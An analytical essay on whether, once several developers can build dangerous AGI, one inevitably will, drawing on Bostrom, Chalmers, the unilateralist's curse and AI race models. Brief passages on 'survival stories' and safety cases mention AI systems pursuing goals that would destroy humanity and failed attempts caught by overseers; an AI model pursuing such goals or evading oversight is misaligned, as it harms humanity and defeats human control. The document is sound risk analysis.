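# If several developers can build dangerous AGI, will some inevitably do so?

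## The argument, its conditional step and what counts as a defeater

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how dangerous such a system would be. Some expect that an AGI without working safeguards would probably cause a global catastrophe, either because it pursued goals its makers never intended or because a terrorist group or hostile state got hold of it. Here, "dangerous AGI" means a system of this kind, and a "developer" is any company, state or group that trains advanced AI systems. Even if dangerous AGI is possible, a question about human conduct remains. If several developers could build it, would at least one do so?

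People who expect a catastrophe from AGI usually answer yes, often in half a sentence. Their answer is the middle step of an argument with three premises:

1. Several developers will be able to build dangerous AGI.
2. If several developers can build dangerous AGI, at least one will.
3. If at least one does, a global catastrophe will probably follow.

The second premise is the conditional step. It is about what people do with an ability once they have it, and a reader can accept the other two premises without accepting this one.

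A numerical example shows how much the argument depends on its conditional step. The chance of catastrophe by this route is the product of three probabilities: that several developers become able to build dangerous AGI, that at least one does so given that several can, and that catastrophe follows given that at least one has. If each is 90 per cent, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance of catastrophe is about 73 per cent. If only the second is lowered, to 50 per cent, the result is about 40 per cent. So someone can think AGI extremely dangerous, expect the ability to build it to spread, and still reasonably think catastrophe by this route is less likely than not.

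### Who has made the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the risks of advanced AI, gave a well-known version of the argument in 2022, in a numbered list of reasons to expect the worst. He argued that humanity cannot just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs (the chips on which developers train AI systems) are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. This prediction is about ability, so it belongs to the first premise. The conditional step comes in the next item, where he argues that building only a weak, harmless system would not help, because more actors will later be able to build a stronger one, "and one of them will do so".

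He derives neither the two years nor the five actors. Elsewhere in the same list, the follower lag (the time between the first developer reaching a capability and others reaching it) is six months, and in one place "six months or three years". The figures are best read as meaning "soon". His version of the argument depends on growth in the number of capable actors. As hardware and methods improve, AGI comes within reach of progressively weaker actors with smaller shares of the world's computing power. He wrote that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the outcome, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

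Two years before that, Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, had described an extreme of this growth, in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thought this most likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, if the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and if organisations cannot keep software secret for long. The intuition came from the state of machine learning at the time. Large organisations made most of the progress, but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources, and the field had strong norms of openness. Bergal also raised a related case, in which somebody builds safe AGI first but it defends poorly against the unsafe AGI that others build soon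 after.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, replied in the discussion of Bergal's post that the world would probably never reach the point where many people can build AGI. Only a couple will be able to at first, and someone will probably build it then. He expected things to get a lot worse or a lot better very quickly after that. This is a stronger form of the conditional step than Yudkowsky's, since it doesn't require many capable developers. Another participant disagreed, and thought it plausible that an actor able to build unaligned AGI has on average only about a 1% chance of doing so, because of regulation or because everyone by then understands the danger. If so, many actors could well gain the ability before any of them used it.

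Kokotajlo did allow that Bergal's world could come about in two ways. There could be a large surplus of computing hardware combined with poor secrecy about methods, or a policy of banning or restricting AGI research could work for some time. The second possibility is a problem for anyone who hopes to escape the argument by delaying AGI, because the number of developers able to build it would keep rising during the delay unless the policy also slowed the spread of chips and know-how.

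### What "can" and "inevitably" mean

None of these writers says exactly what counts as being able to build AGI, and the conditional step is far more plausible on some readings of "able" than on others.

On the loosest reading, a developer can build dangerous AGI if it knows how. Once someone publishes the methods, that includes every well-read university group in the world, so this reading is little help in predicting what will happen if a training run costs more than a university can afford. A stricter reading also requires the chips and the money. In *On Inevitability*, an essay against the belief that superintelligence is bound to come, Borretti (2026) stresses how few developers would qualify. Borretti counts in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward, and says that only two countries, the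 United States and China, are in the race at all. The count of companies looks low, since the essay itself describes researchers moving between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2020, one participant in the thread on Bergal's post doubted that small teams would go on matching big results so cheaply for many more years, once computing cost more than researchers' time.

On the strictest reading, a developer can build dangerous AGI only if it has the know-how, the chips and the money, and nobody is in a position to stop it. Suppose two states each own enough chips but have signed a treaty against building it, with inspectors and penalties that work. On this reading neither state can build dangerous AGI, so the conditional step doesn't apply to them and their restraint is no counterexample to it. The same goes for every law, threat or act of sabotage that succeeds. The step would be false only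 if a set of developers had all they needed, faced no obstacle, and all preferred not to build. That makes the step nearly true by definition, but the argument is no stronger, because the first premise now requires showing that several developers will have the means to build dangerous AGI and that nobody will be able to stop them.

So the middle reading is the useful one, because it leaves the conditional step open to refutation. On that reading, a developer "can" build dangerous AGI if it has the know-how, chips and money, regardless of whether others could interfere.

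"Inevitably" also needs defining. If it means certainly, nobody can assert the step, since a handful of boards and governments might all decline, however unlikely that seems. Borretti counts sunrises and conservation laws as inevitable, but not human actions. If it means eventually, the step is easy to accept but of little use, because almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, including extinction, if only because of thermodynamics. Borretti objects that people move from this sense to a conclusion about the present, arguing that because machines will one day surpass us, we may as well build superintelligence now. That does not follow, just as the certainty of dying some day is not a reason to die today. Borretti suggests writing "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years. Evidence can at least bear on the claim that someone will build dangerous AGI within ten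 years of several developers becoming able to.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more serious case for "eventually" in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He argues that general advances in instruments and understanding keep making neglected lines of research easier, until even a tiny effort succeeds or people reach the same capability by an indirect route. Funding decisions would then affect little besides the order in which capabilities arrive.

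The conjecture gives the conditional step limited support. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, so if the capability is the ability to build AGI, the conjecture supports the first premise but not the second. Someone could reply that the relevant capabilities are those an AGI would provide, such as doing science far faster than people can. In that case, if no other technology would provide them, the conjecture does imply that somebody eventually builds AGI. But Bostrom lists two ways the conjecture could be false, and one is that some technology people could have developed never gets developed, although research continues. Permanent restraint about AGI would be such a case, so citing the conjecture as proof that such restraint is impossible assumes the point at issue.

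*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Bostrom published ten years after the conjecture, offers a way to set the value of n that the argument needs. In it, a vulnerability opens when a destructive technology comes within reach, and closes when people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage from it or when the technology is no longer within reach. For AGI, the relevant period runs from the day several developers can build a dangerous one to the day the world could cope if they did. If somebody finds out how to make AGI safe, or how to defend against it, in fifteen years, restraint has to last fifteen years. If nobody ever does, restraint has to last indefinitely, and "eventually" becomes the relevant sense after all. Bostrom also points out that timing matters even if every technology that people can develop will be developed, because it is better for protective technologies to come first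 and for dangerous ones to arrive in a society more capable of handling them.

### Defeaters

A defeater of the conditional step is a condition under which several developers can build dangerous AGI and none does. The philosopher David Chalmers used the word in a related argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that there will be human-level AI before long, AI more intelligent than any human soon after, and then AI far beyond that, and he qualified each claim with "absent defeaters". Prinz (2013) concluded from this that the outcome is likely but not quite inevitable, and that how likely it is depends on how likely the defeaters are.

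Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. He words this carefully, because if a defeater were anything that would prevent the outcome, his conclusion would be close to trivial. It would mean only that the outcome will happen unless something stops it, which is the same problem that the strict reading of "can" creates.

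The definition rests on the idea that people will do a thing if they have the capacity, are sufficiently motivated and find the circumstances reasonably favourable. Defeaters are therefore either situational or motivational. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back, or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where people come to think the project a bad idea, and active prevention, where people who think so use legal, financial or military means to stop those who do not. Chalmers admits that the line between a circumstance that blocks a capacity and one that shows the capacity was never there is blurry, as with a lack of resources. This matters more here than it did for him, because a developer whose chip supply has been cut off by another government can be classed as either capable but restrained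 or incapable, and that choice determines whether the case counts against the conditional step or the first premise.

He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. He doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. He reports asking cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American military or government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, because prevention at home would only make it more likely that a foreign power would create it first. This is an anecdote about one group, but it illustrates how quickly the risks of advanced AI can become a reason to hurry its development.

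Chalmers also considers an argument much like the conditional step. A believer in the singularity might say that motivational defeaters hardly matter, because a single AI system strongly motivated to create a more intelligent successor is enough to overcome them. Chalmers answers that this may well be right if such a system comes first, but a later one may be subject to controls from the systems already there. Anyone who doubts that one willing developer is enough can give the same answer. Willingness is enough if the developer is the first or if nobody can restrain it, but a later developer has to get past whatever obstacles the earlier ones have put in its way.

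Still, a defeater must apply more widely in the conditional step than in Chalmers's argument. It has to cover every developer that can build dangerous AGI, including new ones as their number grows. If one company decides not to build it, that is a motivational defeater for that company but doesn't defeat the step. Bostrom argues similarly that, for accidental catastrophes, it helps if the first actor to reach a risky technology is cautious only if no rush of incautious actors follows, unless somebody has stabilised the world in the meantime.

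Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general form of the whole argument, with the defeaters in an "unless" clause. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably intercept individuals and small groups who break the law. The world also has no reliable way to solve coordination problems where vital national security interests are at stake. Finally, the people and states with power to act have a wide, recognisably human range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that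 it is false.

### Three ways to escape the conclusion

Since the argument has three premises, there are three places to resist it, and proposals for avoiding catastrophe differ in where they do so.

One way to defeat the argument is to deny its first premise by keeping the number of developers who can build dangerous AGI small, ideally at none or one. Chip controls are one way to do this, as is secrecy about methods, which Bergal singled out as worth investing in. Another is what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, in which the first developer to have a powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else from building one. If Kokotajlo is right that two capable developers are enough, the argument still applies after a policy cuts their number from fifty to two. But the policy would make it much easier to stop the remaining developers from building dangerous AGI, because two developers can watch each other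 and negotiate in a way that fifty cannot.

Another response is to accept that several developers can build dangerous AGI but ensure that none does, through a ban, threats, or a shared unwillingness to build it. Of the three responses, only this one defeats the conditional step.

The last way to defeat the argument is to make AGI harmless, so that no catastrophe follows when somebody builds it. That denies the third premise, and most technical research on AI safety aims at it. The number of developers is a problem here too. If safe AGI is possible but takes longer or costs more to build, one developer's success does not make the next developer's system safe, and Bergal's worry about a safe AGI that cannot defend against unsafe ones applies again.

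Bostrom's four ways of stabilising a vulnerable world fit the same scheme. Restricting a technology's development keeps people from gaining the ability to use it. The other three are ways to stop people who already have that ability: changing the range of human motives, policing individuals far more effectively and governing the world as a whole.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper describes four "survival stories" in which one premise or the other fails. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI systems powerful enough to threaten it. In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.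 In oversight, people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to destroy humanity. Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a fifth story, in which many powerful systems exist and the aligned ones hold the others in check.

Cappelen and colleagues' first premise combines two claims that the three-premise argument separates: that developers will be able to build such systems, and that somebody will. A technical plateau means that nobody ever can. Alignment, oversight and the fifth story all make the result harmless. The cultural plateau is harder to classify because it depends on what the ban covers and when it begins. Cappelen and colleagues mention a radical version that bans producing any chip that could train a sufficiently powerful model. If that ban came early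 enough, no developer would ever be able to build dangerous AGI, and the first premise would fail. A ban on training that began after several developers had the chips and the know-how would be a defeater in the full sense. The two bans may look alike in a treaty, but the second has to restrain developers who could start training next month.

Cappelen and colleagues think a cultural plateau is possible but advise against relying on it. Their first reason is that people don't agree there is any danger to ban. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in an April 2024 interview that governments can bend industries to their will in an emergency, but that "we don't have an emergency", only a line on a graph that a few people believe in. Their second reason is temptation. AI systems have many lucrative uses, and engineers enjoy making them more powerful.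 As people build AI more deeply into their economies and private lives, the next system becomes harder to resist. The philosophers call the moments when this happens points of no return.

Their last difficulty is that developers are in a race, which would remain a problem even if everyone agreed about the danger. Each developer stands to gain vast rewards from success and bears only part of the risk it creates, and if one stops, its rivals go on creating risk. A ban therefore requires decision-makers who think AI is extremely dangerous, think the danger outweighs the benefits, and can coordinate. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues apply this to the suggestion that mass unemployment from automation might turn the public in favour of a ban. They answer that discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy, and that unrest in Europe might produce a European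 ban with no effect on the United States or China. Countries without a ban could then expect faster growth, which would give the others a reason to abandon theirs.

Disagreement about the danger could fade. Cappelen and colleagues describe how opinion might change through public reflection, persuasion by AI systems or, the path they examine most closely, accidents. To have this effect, an accident would have to be large enough to convince people, clearly caused by an AI system, and hard to blame on a feature that engineers could simply correct. It might also give rival governments an obvious point on which to agree. The race is a more lasting obstacle because it comes from the position the developers are in, not from anything they fail to understand.

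The philosophers' remaining doubt is whether a ban would last long enough. They want one that would protect humanity for thousands of years, and they observe that no past disaster that turned people against a technology, such as airships or nuclear reactors, has shaped its development for nearly that long. This is a fair objection to the cultural plateau as a complete answer to the risk. It is much weaker against someone who hopes only to keep several capable developers from building dangerous AGI until safety research catches up. A ban that held for thirty years and then collapsed would not last as long as the philosophers want, but the conditional step would have been false for those thirty years.

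## Why the chance that someone builds rises with the number who can

Shared restraint fails if even one developer builds dangerous AGI, so the number of developers who can build it matters even when each is very unlikely to do so.

Suppose n developers can build dangerous AGI, and each has a probability p of doing so within some period. Each then holds back with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, so that one developer's choice gives no clue to the choices of the rest, the chance that all of them hold back is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one builds is whatever remains:

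1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.05, the chance that at least one developer builds is about 23 per cent with five developers, 40 per cent with ten and 64 per cent with twenty. If p is 0.01, as suggested in the discussion of Bergal's post, the chance is about 5 per cent with five developers and doesn't pass 50 per cent until there are 69.

Real developers differ in how cautious they are. The chance that nobody builds is then the product of each developer's own chance of holding back, so the chance that somebody builds is at least as high as the least cautious developer's. If nine developers each have a 1 per cent chance of building and a tenth has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that somebody builds is 54 per cent. Persuading all nine cautious developers to give up AGI for good would only lower it to 50 per cent, whereas making the tenth as cautious as the others would lower it to just under 10 per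 cent. For a given average, any spread in caution raises the chance that somebody builds. The average here is 5.9 per cent, and if all ten developers had that probability, the chance would be 46 per cent instead of 54.

More years raise the chance in the same way as more developers. If p is each developer's chance per year, and decisions in different years are also independent, then with five developers at 5 per cent each, the chance that at least one builds within four years is 64 per cent, the same as for twenty developers in one year.

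### When developers decide for the same reasons

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that developers act independently. They read much of the same research, buy similar chips and answer to a small number of governments, so whatever stops one may well stop the others.

Suppose that half the time some shared cause, such as a treaty or a visible disaster, makes every developer abstain, and that otherwise each builds with probability 0.1. The average p is still 0.05, but the results are different:

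| Developers | Independent decisions | Shared cause half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | just under 50% |

The last column never exceeds 50 per cent, however many developers there are, because in half of all cases nobody builds. Each developer that holds back is also evidence that the shared cause is present. After twenty hold back, the probability of a shared cause rises from 50 to 89 per cent, and the chance that a twenty-first developer builds falls from 5 to about 1 per cent.

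The ceiling holds only if the shared cause lasts. If governments had to renegotiate the treaty every year, with an even chance of success each time, the chance that at least one of twenty developers builds would be 44 per cent in the first year and 94 per cent within five years.

Developers can also learn from one another's failures. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an advanced AI system is safe, gives the formula as a naive estimate of the chance that at least one of n AI subsystems causes an unacceptable outcome on its own. It is naive partly because people who catch one system in a failed attempt will watch similar systems more closely. That helps only if they catch a failed attempt before another attempt succeeds. Similarly, a training run that went wrong in public, with limited damage, could lower p for every developer, but if the first dangerous AGI causes a global catastrophe,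 developers will learn from it too late to prevent the harm.

As the number of developers grows, the chance that somebody builds approaches certainty, provided that their decisions are independent and no developer's chance, p, falls below a fixed minimum above zero. With a minimum of 1 per cent, the chance that somebody builds is at least 90 per cent with 230 developers and at least 99 per cent with 459. Without a minimum, it can level off far lower. If the first developer has a 10 per cent chance and each newcomer has half the chance of the one before, the chance that somebody builds stays below 19 per cent for any number of developers.

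### The unilateralist's curse

One reason each developer's chance of building, p, may have a floor even when developers can see the danger is that they make mistakes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that honest error is enough. When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the act happens more often than is best, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the last goes ahead because it thinks the benefits exceed the harms, and the temperature drops by almost a degree.

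In their model, an act has a true value V* for the world, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each of N actors estimates this value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too low as too high. If F is their cumulative distribution (the probability that an error falls below a given size), one actor's chance of mistaking a harmful act for a good one is

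p = 1 − F(−V*)

which is the chance of an error large enough to outweigh the harm. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, as before. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error. Each actor then has a 16 per cent chance of getting it wrong. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four actors, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty.

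These figures depend heavily on how large the harm is relative to the errors. If the harm is three times a typical error, each actor misjudges it about once in 740 cases, and the chance that at least one of twenty actors does so is less than 3 per cent. The curse would therefore hardly apply to a catastrophe that every developer could see coming. It is a worry with AGI because informed people disagree so much about the danger that some of them must be making large errors, whoever is right.

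The winner's curse in auctions works the same way. The bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much. Bostrom and colleagues also contrast their result with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the average judgement of a large group tends to be close to the truth. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest judgement in the group, which tends to move further above the truth as the group grows.

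The actors in this model all want what is best for everyone, and none is biased towards optimism in advance. Even among developers that would all stop if they thought AGI too dangerous, one could sincerely misjudge the danger and build it. The model also assumes that the act has the same value whoever performs it. In practice, developers often think it matters a great deal who builds AGI first, and the resulting race can raise p further.

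In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out and a German bomb seemed likely, Rotblat confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. The case also shows that people's decisions may not be independent, and that a shared influence can increase the danger, since the outbreak of war gave every physicist with the same secret the same reason to reveal it.

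### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, actors who care about the common good and know that any of them could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same.

If developers pooled their evidence about the risks, their estimates might converge. But this takes time, the developers may not all know of one another, and some of the evidence may be dangerous to share. They may also still disagree after hearing all of it.

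Actors who cannot communicate can still correct for the curse by reasoning, much as a sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. An actor's decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back, so each should ask what the act is likely to be worth if its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the extra caution needed in a simple case, where the true value varies around zero about as much as the errors in the estimates do. Two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead with a harmful act worth −1 from about 50 per cent to 9, while the chance for a beneficial act worth +1 falls only from nearly 100 per cent to 94.

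An actor can also keep its own opinion and let the group decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would work, because it leaves only one judge. More practically, actors can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and act on that. In calculations for five actors, a majority vote did almost as well as knowing the true value.

All of these are harder to apply to AGI. If every developer obeys its own country's laws, the country with the most optimistic view will decide for the world. A vote among developers able to build AGI would leave out those that never acquired the ability because they thought AGI too dangerous, so the voters would be more optimistic than informed people in general. A voter might also intend to go ahead whatever the result. The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something, which is a problem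 for any treaty that every capable state has to ratify.

### Whether people correct for it

Perfectly rational actors would make the correction without being told to, which weakens the link between the number of actors and the risk. Suppose twenty actors each receive a private signal of whether a project is good or bad. The signals are right 80 per cent of the time, good and bad projects are equally common, and going ahead with a bad project does as much harm as missing a good one. If all the actors follow their own signals, at least one of them will go ahead with a bad project 99 per cent of the time that the project is bad.

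But a rational actor would not always follow a favourable sign. Its choice matters only if the other nineteen hold back, and if they are all following their signs, their holding back means that they saw nineteen unfavourable signs, which easily outweigh one favourable sign. If every actor always held back, the others' restraint would carry no information, and a favourable sign would be worth following after all. In equilibrium, each actor with a favourable sign goes ahead about 11 per cent of the time. Somebody then goes ahead with a bad project 37 per cent of the time, and adding more actors hardly changes that. Each actor's p falls as the number of actors rises, with no fixed minimum.

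This takes a lot of reasoning, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage it. A developer would also have to believe that its rivals judge the danger as well as it does, and that they held back out of caution rather than because they couldn't build AGI.

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people behave when everyone who can impose an event on a group has the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios. In others, members of the public played economic games.

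Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a computer simulation of one of the games. A prize is in box A or box B, with equal probability. Each player gets a private clue pointing to one of the boxes and is told the probability that the clue is right, which ranges from 51 to 100 per cent. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on B, in which case everybody gets B. The players have to decide how reliable a clue must be before they insist on B.

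In the simulation, which only approximates the experimental data, players in a group of three want a clue that is about 76 per cent reliable, very close to the best threshold of 75. In a group of fifty they want about 77 per cent, far below the best threshold of about 97. If fifty players all use a threshold of 77 and the prize is in box A, somebody wrongly insists on B about 94 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 97, this happens about 6 per cent of the time, and if the prize is in B, the group still finds it 98 per cent of the time.

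Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes turned down an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often. But the fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

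That exception may fit AGI fairly well while only a few developers can build it, and less well as more gain the ability. Even a small group might not feel much responsibility if each developer expected a rival to go ahead anyway. In Baldava's version of the game, the larger prize is one dollar. These experiments are better evidence that people ignore group size than of what a company's board would do with billions of dollars at stake.

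### Mavericks and institutions

Another objection is that the world has often benefited from people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought this wrong. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also concedes that the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Their main reply is that people in the past may have been far too deferential, so the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. The earlier version also suggests that centuries of bets on science and innovation may really have been a single large bet that succeeded by luck, which would make the long record of success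 weaker evidence than it looks.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, gives Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman as further examples of people who were right to act alone. It also argues that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the possible harms, and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Some readers replied that new technology is different. One wrote that somebody else would soon have invented the machine gun, so its inventor mostly affected the timing, whereas some future inventions could end humanity.

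The examples of Ellsberg and Tubman are a good reason not to adopt conformity as a general rule, but they don't weaken the conditional step. They show that someone in a large enough group may well defy the majority, and a developer who does so over AGI could easily be wrong, even though Tubman was right about slavery. The point about altruists is more serious. If altruists are a minor factor, the chance that somebody builds dangerous AGI depends mostly on ambition, rivalry and disbelief, and the unilateralist's curse explains little of it.

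In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. Many cities could probably afford to release enough sulphates to cool the planet, but it is hard to imagine one doing so while the rest of the world objected. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the harm. In markets, overconfident entrepreneurs mostly fail, but society benefits from their attempts.

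In the formula, an effective institution is a shared cause that lowers p for many developers at once. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection ready, as with small chances of extreme harm, areas that governments barely regulate, and new technologies. Armstrong's example of all three was future AI, not the AI of 2016. Drug testing developed after a long history of harmful medicines, but there may be no such history to learn from with AGI.

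### How the number of capable developers grows

The number of developers able to build AGI depends heavily on what it costs to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods cut the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, and with hardware prices constant, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years and less than $5 million in three.

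To get this figure, they used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then estimated how much ability extra compute adds by comparing models within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in training compute. They attributed any improvement in leading models that extra compute could not explain to better methods.

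Three families are a small sample, and the estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year. After two years, the billion-dollar run could therefore cost anywhere from $400,000 to $1 billion. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a study of whether AI could accelerate its own development. The study combines four of these estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, meant mainly to describe the cost of running a trained model. If training costs fell at the same rate, the run would cost about $160 million after two years, which is still beyond most organisations.

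Yudkowsky predicts that AGI will come within reach of ever weaker actors, and falling costs are one way this could happen. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect. Falling costs also let the largest investors train better models for the same money, so they need not lose their lead. But if AGI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a leader's further progress doesn't stop others from reaching that level.

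As a rough example, suppose five developers can afford the billion-dollar training run, and the number doubles each time the price halves. If the price fell to a sixth of its level each year, 180 developers could afford the run after two years. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of building dangerous AGI, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from 5 per cent to 84 per cent.

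Small developers may benefit less than this suggests. Ho and colleagues assumed, for lack of data, that methods improve at the same rate for small training runs as for large ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), larger developers gain more, because some of the most important improvements work best at large scale. Those improvements can also look unimpressive in small tests, so a developer without much compute may overlook them. Larger developers may not keep this advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they were making their runs larger. A lasting shortage of compute might force them to find ways to get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do.

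The price of a training run also leaves out much of what it takes to build AGI. A developer needs skilled researchers, knowledge of the methods, money for experiments and failed runs, and chips that a government may refuse to let it buy. An improvement that a company keeps secret lowers only that company's costs. Other omissions make the estimate too cautious. Hardware tends to get cheaper, and a group that steals a finished model has no training to pay for. Ho and colleagues also excluded a shortcut that followers can take, which is to distill a model by training it with the help of other, often larger, models. Measured lags between developers reflect more of these factors than any estimate of training costs.

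As the number of developers grows, their decisions probably also become more independent. A single treaty might bind five companies in two countries, but a group of 180 developers would probably include some in countries that had never signed it and some that inspectors didn't know about.

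## Why a developer that sees the danger might build anyway

In the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, each developer's chance of building dangerous AGI, p, is an assumed input. One reason p may be above zero is that developers misjudge the danger. Another is rivalry. Even a developer that judges the danger correctly and would prefer that nobody built dangerous AGI may build it because it expects someone else to.

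### How a race lowers safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that the world avoids disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

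*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) assigns a payoff of 1 to a team that wins without a disaster, and 0 to every team if there is a disaster. If another team wins and its AI is safe, each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

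Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, and a disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone. The teams cut safety all the same. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking gives the runner-up a payoff of about s − Δ, and accepting defeat gives it (1 − e)s, so it prefers to overtake whenever s is above Δ/e. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

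s = Δ/e

or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. A leader whose advantage would pay for a fifth of full safety chooses s = 0.2 when enmity is 1, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's expected advantage. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). When μ is no greater than e, the average chance of disaster is

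1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

and a longer version of the formula covers larger values of μ. A high μ means that teams differ a lot in capability compared with what safety costs them.

| Teams | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 65% |

Halving enmity helps much more with two teams than with ten.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67 per cent if both know both teams' capabilities. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take more precautions, but close races are more common, and a leader that knows its rival is just behind gives up nearly all its precautions.

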